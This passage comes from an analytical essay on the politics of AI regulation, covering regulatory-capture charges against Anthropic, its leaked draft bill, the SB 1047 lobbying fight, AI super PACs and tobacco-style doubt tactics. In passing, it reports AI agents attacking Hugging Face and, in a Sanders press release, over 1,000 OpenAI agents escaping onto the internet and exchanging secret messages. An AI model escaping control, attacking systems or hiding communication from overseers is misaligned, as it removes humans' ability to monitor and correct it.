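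These counts measure how often experts mentioned each channel, not how much influence companies gained through it. The table may have prompted some answers, and the researchers found some interviewees through acquaintances. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point, when very little such policy existed.

Later events fit the experts' fear of weak rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest bills "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. Legislators may have copied industry practice because it was sensible, or because companies would tolerate nothing stricter.

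### The accusation against Anthropic

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, made an early version of the accusation in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging laws. Ng was particularly worried about licensing, which is the kind of barrier Stigler described. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Senate that May for an agency to license the most powerful models.

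In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in reply to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption.

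Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could easily comply (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He said a regulator would resemble the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, with AI models waiting in line for approval while China raced ahead. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to write proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors".

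Amodei has the stronger argument about start-ups, since the rules Anthropic supported exempt nearly all of them. Anthropic also would not be the only company able to comply, because Google and Microsoft can pay for safety tests at least as easily. If large AI companies were working together to use regulation against newcomers, they would probably support the same bills, and they often do not. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the state's bill while OpenAI objected to its wording on AI.

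Kahn thinks food safety rules probably favour restaurant chains over small restaurants, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. AI rules could likewise favour large companies and still benefit the public. Even if Sacks were right that rules would help Anthropic somewhat, he would still need to show that they would leave the public worse off.

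### Who would pay for Anthropic's proposals

The exemptions do not settle whether Anthropic's proposals would favour it over other large companies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes regulating them as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

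Large developers, including Anthropic, would pay for these tests. Under the *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay, fines for breaking the rules would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Companies that followed the rules would not get immunity from lawsuits. This counts against the accusation of regulatory capture, because immunity is one of the most valuable things an industry can get from a regulator.

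Even so, the tests would cost Anthropic less than a rival that currently does fewer of them. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said a large company can gain an advantage by asking the government to turn its existing practices into law, because this costs it little and forces competitors up to the same level. Anthropic is well placed to do this because it was the first major technology company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. But the order of events doesn't show whether a company is seeking an advantage, since one that sincerely believed in its safety practices would also adopt them before asking for a law.

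Amodei's proposals became more ambitious in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to make its competitors do the same.

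The agreement between companies looks most like classic regulatory capture, in which regulation helps established firms limit competition. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Much of the burden would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models and might pay higher prices in the meantime. Such an agreement does not fit well with his claim that Anthropic's proposals put frontier companies at a disadvantage. The public could still benefit overall if the delay prevented a disaster.

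A slowdown could also protect whichever company is in the lead, which was arguably Anthropic by September 2026. If one company is six months ahead of another and a law halves everyone's rate of progress, the follower will need twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current position.

The details of the limit could reverse this effect. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. His example of a speed limit was a waiting period before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait.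 A wait that applied only to record-breaking models would delay the leader and let its rivals catch up.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. No rule required the delay, and its competitors were free to continue. The delay therefore hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, which is the opposite of what regulatory capture would predict. However, a company preparing to sell shares can also benefit from looking careful.

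Anthropic would probably gain most from the measures against China that Amodei attached to his principles. He wanted the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation, or training a cheaper model on the output of someone else's. American chipmakers would lose sales, Chinese developers would lose access to chips and data centres, and Anthropic would face weaker competition. Sacks could hardly cite these measures as evidence of a plot against American start-ups, but they would raise a rival's costs more directly than any safety test. Amodei justified them by arguing that they would let democracies slow down without losing their lead.

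### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, between Amodei's two essays on pacing, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates were angry that the draft required so little, whereas Sacks's theory predicts expensive requirements that rivals would struggle to meet.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack, which Amodei had used to argue for a slowdown, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it would not have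 met this standard without evidence that something far worse was about to happen.

The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The journalist Shakeel Hashim noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

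Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic itself had warned about this in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and had suggested that the government set standards for evaluators and assign them to developers at random.

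| | June framework | Leaked draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, with licensing and random assignment as options | Evaluators certify themselves and developers may pay them | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Blocking a model | An agency acts on listed violations, directly or through a court | Commerce must convince a court of an imminent risk | Government can block releases and internal training, following a set procedure |

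The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The draft clearly fell short of that. Hashim thought it was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. He did prefer the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

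Under these terms, frontier companies would have saved money, the public would have carried more of the risk, and small rivals would have paid nothing extra. The draft is therefore poor evidence for Sacks's accusation. It better supports the fear of weak rules that Wei and colleagues heard from their experts. They had also noted that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Encode, one of the Baptists in Yandle's terms, had backed the Massachusetts bill alongside Anthropic but rejected this draft after reading it closely.

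Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company that has just lost a product to a sudden government order may fear arbitrary decisions by officials without wanting to escape regulation altogether. Still, involving a judge would have made it much harder for Commerce to stop a dangerous model from any other company.

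Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as an attempt to turn the June framework into legislative language for congressional offices that had asked for it. In a reply quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. He said that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state laws untouched. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and agreed that the standard for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never used the power.

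Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, was not persuaded. He granted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but thought a company's starting offer shows what it would accept. The speed limit was a new idea, which explains why the draft left it out, but newness cannot explain why the draft also left out licences for evaluators, which Anthropic had discussed in June.

The November essay restored much of what the draft had left out, including licensed evaluators. It also went beyond the June framework by proposing that the government be able to block training inside a company as well as public releases. The backlash and the midterm elections earlier that month may each have pushed Anthropic towards stricter rules. The elections gave the Democrats control of Congress from January, which made strict legislation more likely whatever Anthropic asked for.

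### Who should write the rules

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks much of this argument about Anthropic's motives is beside the point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei believes what he says and has a conscience, but objected to letting a company design its own regulation because commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways. He pointed out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and argued that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

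Karpf's best example was the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The government requires those supervisors to be there and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expected something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were examining, while matching the full salary would make them depend on the industry for their pay.

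In November, Amodei answered that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that refused to go along could endanger the public. In September, he had also asked governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators. So Karpf was wrong to suggest that Amodei simply wanted the industry to regulate itself. But Amodei's answer does not address the risk that a company asking for binding rules could have too much say in what they are.

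The leaked draft supports Karpf's argument because it shows how much the proposals could change between a public framework and a private negotiation. Legislators who relied on Anthropic to tell them what safety required would have received three different answers in six months.

The June framework offered a partial solution to the pay problem. Evaluators could draw their salaries from a common industry fund, so that no company would pay its own examiner, and they might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. But the fund would have to compete with salaries of $400,000 to attract the same people, and the money would still come from the industry.

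## How doubt about superintelligence can be organised to prevent regulation

A company can avoid safety rules by persuading legislators that there is no danger to regulate. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) examines whether companies might do this with superintelligence. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation as a whole.

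Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which people voice to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which they voice to achieve something else, such as defeating a law or protecting a research budget. The same statement could be either, depending on the speaker's purpose. An academic and a lobbyist might both say that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and some speakers have both purposes.

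### The tobacco precedent

Baum's main precedent was the tobacco industry. By 1950 medical journals had published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies responded. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had convinced them that it was better to fund science than to shun it, because their money could support researchers who doubted the link with disease and keep a controversy going.

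This strategy can succeed without convincing anyone that cigarettes are safe. Officials who believe the science is unsettled have a reason to wait for more research, and the companies keep selling in the meantime. Baum noted that the strategy targeted officials and the public, not other scientists. Industries and opponents of regulation later used the same approach on acid rain and global warming.

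Baum gave four reasons why organised doubt could work even better for superintelligence. The people who understand the technology best are often the ones building it, and they and their employers could lose from restrictions. He compared this to having the agronomists who cultivate tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Doubt was also common among academic computer scientists with no ties to industry. Many had become wary of grand predictions because their field had lost funding after failing to live up to them, in slumps called "AI winters". The public would probably trust these academics more than a company spokesman, and a company could quote them whether or not they wanted to help it.

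His other two reasons were the nature of the uncertainty and the companies' control of media. Scientists can demonstrate the basic physics of global warming in a laboratory, but nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and experimenting on one that did might be catastrophic. Some of the companies working on advanced AI, such as Google and Facebook, also run services where people get their news.

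In 2018 Baum found little politicised scepticism of this kind. Nobody was running advertising campaigns to cast doubt on superintelligence, and most sceptics argued politely in journals. He saw hints of politicisation among academics protecting their field's reputation and among executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, though he did not claim to know their motives. A survey of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risks.

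Baum also thought companies might profess concern instead. An AI company could talk about safety so that legislators would leave it alone, much as polluters advertise their green credentials to seem responsible. This makes his theory hard to test, because a company could be acting politically whether it played the danger down or talked it up. Companies reveal more by how they respond when a legislature proposes a binding rule.

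### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), the bill required developers of the most costly and powerful models to test whether they could enable attacks on public infrastructure or highly damaging cyberattacks. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

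The Nation (2024) reported in August that none of the major AI companies supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it strongly, while others let trade associations object for them or asked for a weaker bill. Some of these companies had warned publicly about catastrophic risks, so their reluctance fits Baum's suggestion that professed concern can be a substitute for regulation. Anthropic fits less well because, after Wiener amended the bill that month, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not endorse the bill.

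The bill's loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that later complained about state AI laws on behalf of small developers. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reported that a16z also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill.

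Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter in which start-ups made the opponents' most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right. Early versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it.

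R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* also inaccurately claimed that one provision would require developers to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty, and the August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed the required level of confidence among four points that opponents had seriously misrepresented. The others included perjury and the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. After an early amendment, this requirement applied only to copies under the developer's own control, which excluded those downloaded by other people.

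*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the duties were too vague for anyone to know whether they had met them. The bill required protections "appropriate" to the risk, but leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate. This is a better argument than the one about prison, because a conscientious developer could reasonably hesitate to swear to something so unclear. Wiener seems to have accepted part of it, since the August amendments removed the criminal penalty.

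Opponents were also partly right about open models. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats warned that large developers would stop releasing models if they were liable for what other people did with them, which would hurt small companies that relied on those models. Brookings acknowledged a related flaw in the 16 May version of the bill, which let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. A later version transferred responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. Original developers still risked liability for smaller changes, so the worry was reasonable, but predictions that the bill would destroy open-source AI went much too far.

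Only one of these objections questioned the danger itself. House members complained in their letter that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks" and neglected harms that Californians already faced. Nearly all the other objections were about the damage the law would do. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians' security a laudable goal, but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology.

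This is also a tobacco strategy, though not the one Baum described. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on the industry's resistance to taxes and marketing restrictions. It found that cigarette companies exaggerated a proposed policy's costs and denied its benefits to make it seem to lead to a dysfunctional future. The companies predicted lost jobs and said the rules would turn ordinary people into criminals. They also argued that big business would profit, which resembles the accusations of regulatory capture against Anthropic.

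People who sincerely oppose a law also predict that it will do harm, so this resemblance is weak evidence of bad faith. The false claims are stronger evidence, especially where opponents repeated them after Wiener had publicly corrected them. Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter of 2 August in reply to one that Wiener had sent the firm a month earlier.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. If we take Newsom at his word, doubt about the danger did not defeat the bill. But he may have had reasons he did not state, and nobody outside his office knows how much the lobbying mattered.

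Some of the disagreement would have existed without any lobbying. Among prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community and advised supporters of regulation to take them into account in their next attempt.

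Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. A California Assembly analysis noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, not ensure that they could. Ulucanlar and colleagues found that the tobacco industry tried to delay or weaken the policies it could not defeat. The opponents of SB 1047 got a veto, a year's delay and then a weaker law, although some of the provisions Wiener dropped had been badly drafted.

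### Two networks of super PACs

The next campaign, over who would write the laws, began in August 2025, when investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The Next Web (2026) reported that the wider industry made the same demand, arguing that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge.

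*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Leading the Future gave most of the money it spent to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones.

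OpenAI comes close to the mixture Baum anticipated. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and two years later its president, Greg Brockman, was paying for a campaign against strict regulation. But Brockman gave his own money, and he and Altman may disagree about regulation.

Public First, a rival network, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending its gift on elections. That condition may make little difference, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and it has given $15.4 million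 to a super PAC for Democrats and $7.9 million to one for Republicans.

When Leading the Future launched, the Washington Post reported that it wanted to "quash a philosophical debate that has divided the tech industry" over whether AI might overpower humanity. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes the report. If that was the aim, it is the clearest case so far of what Baum feared, which was that wealthy interests would pay to end an argument about superintelligence. However, the quoted words are the newspaper's, and the network's advertisements did not address that debate.

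Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's super PACs praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Polls showed that voters in both parties distrusted AI, so praising a candidate for being good to the AI industry might have lost votes.

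Voters were therefore relying partly on advertisements about other issues to choose the representatives who would regulate AI. The networks were not trying to change the public's view of the danger, and they may have preferred that voters not think about it. This could still distort policy, because a legislator might feel grateful to donors whose cause never came up in the campaign.

Some of the money was also hard to trace. Birnbaum (2026) reported on a Campaign Legal Center complaint accusing American Mission and Think Big of routing more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. A marketing agency invited a reporter from WIRED (2026) to join a social media campaign in which content creators promoted American AI, and the magazine noted that many creators do not disclose who pays them. Viewers who watch a parent explain how AI keeps the family organised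 may not realise that the video is political advertising.

### The race against Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. AI did come up in this race. Leading the Future's first advertisement against him, which Slashdot also quotes from the Washington Post, said that his bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would eliminate jobs, crush innovation and "fail to keep people safe". Like the opponents of SB 1047, the advertisement criticised the bill without suggesting that AI was harmless.

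*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026), which also counted other groups that favoured safety rules, put his total support at $19 million. Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

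Leading the Future wanted Bores, an author of an AI safety law, to lose, and he did, although it spent less than half as much as its opponents. But Lasher, who won, also supported regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety, and on the night of his victory he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". We don't know whether the advertisements caused the result, since Bores might have lost anyway, or might have lost votes because of the millions spent on his behalf.

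A super PAC can benefit from a race like this even if the winner owes it nothing. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political money, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought both sides mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation. A politician who saw what happened to Bores might stay silent about superintelligence. The public would then hear less about the risk, even though nobody had argued that it was small.

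### Backing winners and changing outcomes

Super PACs often cite the share of their candidates who win, but that share can be high even if their money achieves nothing. If a group supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, on average 19 will win anyway. If the group's money made victory certain for all 20, it would have a perfect record but would have added an average of only one seat.

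The AI networks took this approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks had similarly high success rates in the spring and summer. According to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held, and Public First Action had won every race except Bores's.

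According to Sledge, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, mostly into competitive races. They were far more cautious in the general election. Shortly before the vote, he calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the cycle.

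Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also lists losses for Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that had supported defeated Republicans in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Public First did better in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost.

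White's headline figures make the defeat look larger than it was for AI companies. By the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided so far, and the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns. But about $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio, which had nothing to do with AI. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, so the categories did not depend on who won.

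The spending may have had some effect despite the losses. Republicans did badly overall, and Graham might have lost by more without the help. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed some key results to anger over data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On the evidence so far, the industry's money probably changed few results in November, though it may have decided some primaries. If politicians have noticed this, the networks will find it harder to frighten them.

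### How far the comparison with tobacco goes

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) can make the comparison more exact. It examines how five industries and organisations, including tobacco, coal and sugar companies, created doubt about the harm they did. It identifies 28 tactics, five of which were used by every group. Goldberg and Vandenberg consider these five the best signs that someone is manufacturing doubt.

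| Tactic | Campaign against SB 1047 | AI super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the design of unwelcome studies | Not among the main claims | Not among the main claims |
| Win support from reputable people | Prominent academics objected, but nobody has shown that companies recruited them | Supported politicians, not scientists |
| Misrepresent data | Misrepresented the bill | Often avoided the subject of AI |
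| Use exaggerated language | Yes, such as the threat of prison | Yes, such as rules that would "crush innovation" |
| Influence government | Yes, through lobbying | Yes, through elections |

The clearest matches with the tobacco strategy are exaggeration and influence over government, which are common to most lobbying campaigns. The tactics that deal with scientific evidence are mostly missing. Buying advertisements for a friendly candidate can weaken regulation, but it does not make anyone more doubtful about superintelligence. People who call this a repeat of the tobacco strategy are using the phrase to mean any well-financed resistance to regulation.

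A more basic difference between the tobacco and superintelligence cases is what was known. Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts". Cigarette companies denied a link between smoking and disease that doctors had already found in patients, whereas nobody has observed what a superintelligence would do. Researchers who study the question disagree widely, so an executive who calls the danger remote is not denying an established result. An executive could still manufacture doubt about narrower matters, for example by hiding a test in which a model escaped its owner's control.

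Historians also know far more about the tobacco companies' intentions than about those of AI companies. Lawsuits in the United States forced the tobacco companies to disclose more than 14 million internal documents. In one, from 1989, Philip Morris planned to "talk in a variety of voices", sometimes as itself and sometimes as independent scientists or the smoker. Nobody has published comparable plans from an AI company, which could mean that none exist or that no court has demanded them.

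Leading the Future's demand for a national rulebook is a closer parallel to tobacco lobbying. Tobacco companies supported state laws that stopped towns from passing stricter ones, which Ulucanlar and colleagues classify as closing off future legislation. The comparison holds if a federal law would cancel state rules and put little in their place, but a strong federal law could protect people better than a collection of weak state laws.

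Baum was therefore right that AI companies and their investors would spend heavily to avoid regulation, but they have spent little of that money on promoting doubt about superintelligence. One likely reason is that some of them promote the prospect of superintelligence themselves. OpenAI could hardly tell legislators that very powerful AI is impossible while telling investors that the company is building it. Baum's first reason also played out differently than he expected. The people building AI did have an incentive to play down the danger, but Jacob Coxon and the 1,300 employees who signed the July letter emphasised it instead.

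### Honest doubt

Many people doubt the danger without wanting to protect the industry. Cal Newport, for example, attacks AI companies for frightening people. His argument that larger language models will not lead to superintelligence is technical, so engineers can check it against what the models do. AI has already passed some limits that earlier sceptics thought would hold.

Newport's doubt is not obviously useful to the companies either, because he believes that chasing superintelligence can do harm even if nobody ever reaches it. Someone with that view could support strict rules on how companies build and sell AI. Opponents of regulation need to argue both that superintelligence is unlikely to be dangerous and that nothing else about AI calls for a new law, and Newport makes only the first claim.

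Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* argues that policy suffers when sceptics keep quiet. Its author, an artist who explores AI's failures, has watched people in policy meetings apologise for sounding like sceptics before raising a concern. The apology gives them credibility with the group, but it also makes it harder to challenge poorly supported claims about the future. If everyone in a meeting has to accept that superintelligence is coming, nobody will ask how much of a safety budget should depend on that assumption.

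A company's interest in a doubt does not tell us whether the doubt is correct. Andreessen Horowitz would profit from lighter regulation whether superintelligence were a serious danger or an imaginary one, so we would expect its support in either case. Baum likewise took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and even thought politicised scepticism could do some good if it stopped a harmful regulation.

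Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to reject a law. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is also $1 billion, so the rule is worth considering even though the disaster will probably never happen. A sceptic who thinks the reduction is ten times smaller would put the benefit at $100 million and should vote against the rule. The sceptic and the rule's supporters disagree about the size of the reduction, and pointing out that the risk is hypothetical does not help either side estimate it.

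The House letter's preference for demonstrable risks has the same difficulty. Waiting for proof makes sense for biased hiring software, where early cases reveal the problem and legislators can still correct it. Baum pointed out that by the time anyone could prove superintelligence was catastrophic, it might be too late to stop it. But a legislature that required no evidence could justify almost any restriction by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Legislators have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on before a catastrophe, and they need sceptics to tell them when a warning has too little.

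Sponsors can mislead the public even when every sceptic they fund is sincere. In a group of 100 experts, 30 might doubt the danger and 70 take it seriously. If sponsors pay for each doubter to appear at five events while the others appear at one each, doubters will make up 150 of the 220 appearances, or 68%. The audience will then think that most experts are doubters. Donors who favour safety research can produce the same effect in the other direction.

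Baum suggested that honest sceptics could turn down speaking invitations from hosts who only want to use their remarks politically. That would make it harder for companies to use their credibility, but legislators would then hear more from people paid to attend.

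## How safety campaigners' alarm can misdirect policy

Campaigners who sincerely expect a catastrophe can misdirect policy as badly as companies that pay to spread doubt about the risk. They may choose a message because it moves people, whether or not it informs them. They may ask for laws that suit only the worst outcome, or lose their audience by predicting a catastrophe by a date that passes without one. Some of the best evidence of these problems comes from research meant to help campaigners persuade people.

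### Messages chosen for their effect

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, wanted to know which news articles and videos made people take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed 500 people for the group. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

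Georgiadis counted any increase as a success. By that standard, a video that frightened someone into raising their estimate from 10% to 90% would do better than one that explained the subject well but left the estimate unchanged. The study also had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning may guess which answer the researcher wants.

One reader of the results did not want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare". Someone replying on behalf of the project argued that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know. That answers the charge of cruelty, but it doesn't show whether 20.3% was a better estimate than 13.5%.

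In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Every story made readers more concerned, but the stories about a victim had a larger effect, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

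One person's story reveals almost nothing about how common a harm is, yet readers of these stories worried more than readers who learned more about the harm's scale. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was hypothetical, whereas the others came from news reports. This result gives campaigners a reason to prefer imagined disasters to real injustices, though it doesn't prove that fiction works better than fact, because a nerve agent is more frightening than biased software however anyone describes it. The researchers took no position on whether raising concern was good, and warned that vivid stories could go too far.

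Politicians choose vivid details too. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. It quoted three of the messages, including "We should obey collective". Readers could not tell whether those three were typical or the most sinister.

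### Campaigning on jobs to prevent extinction

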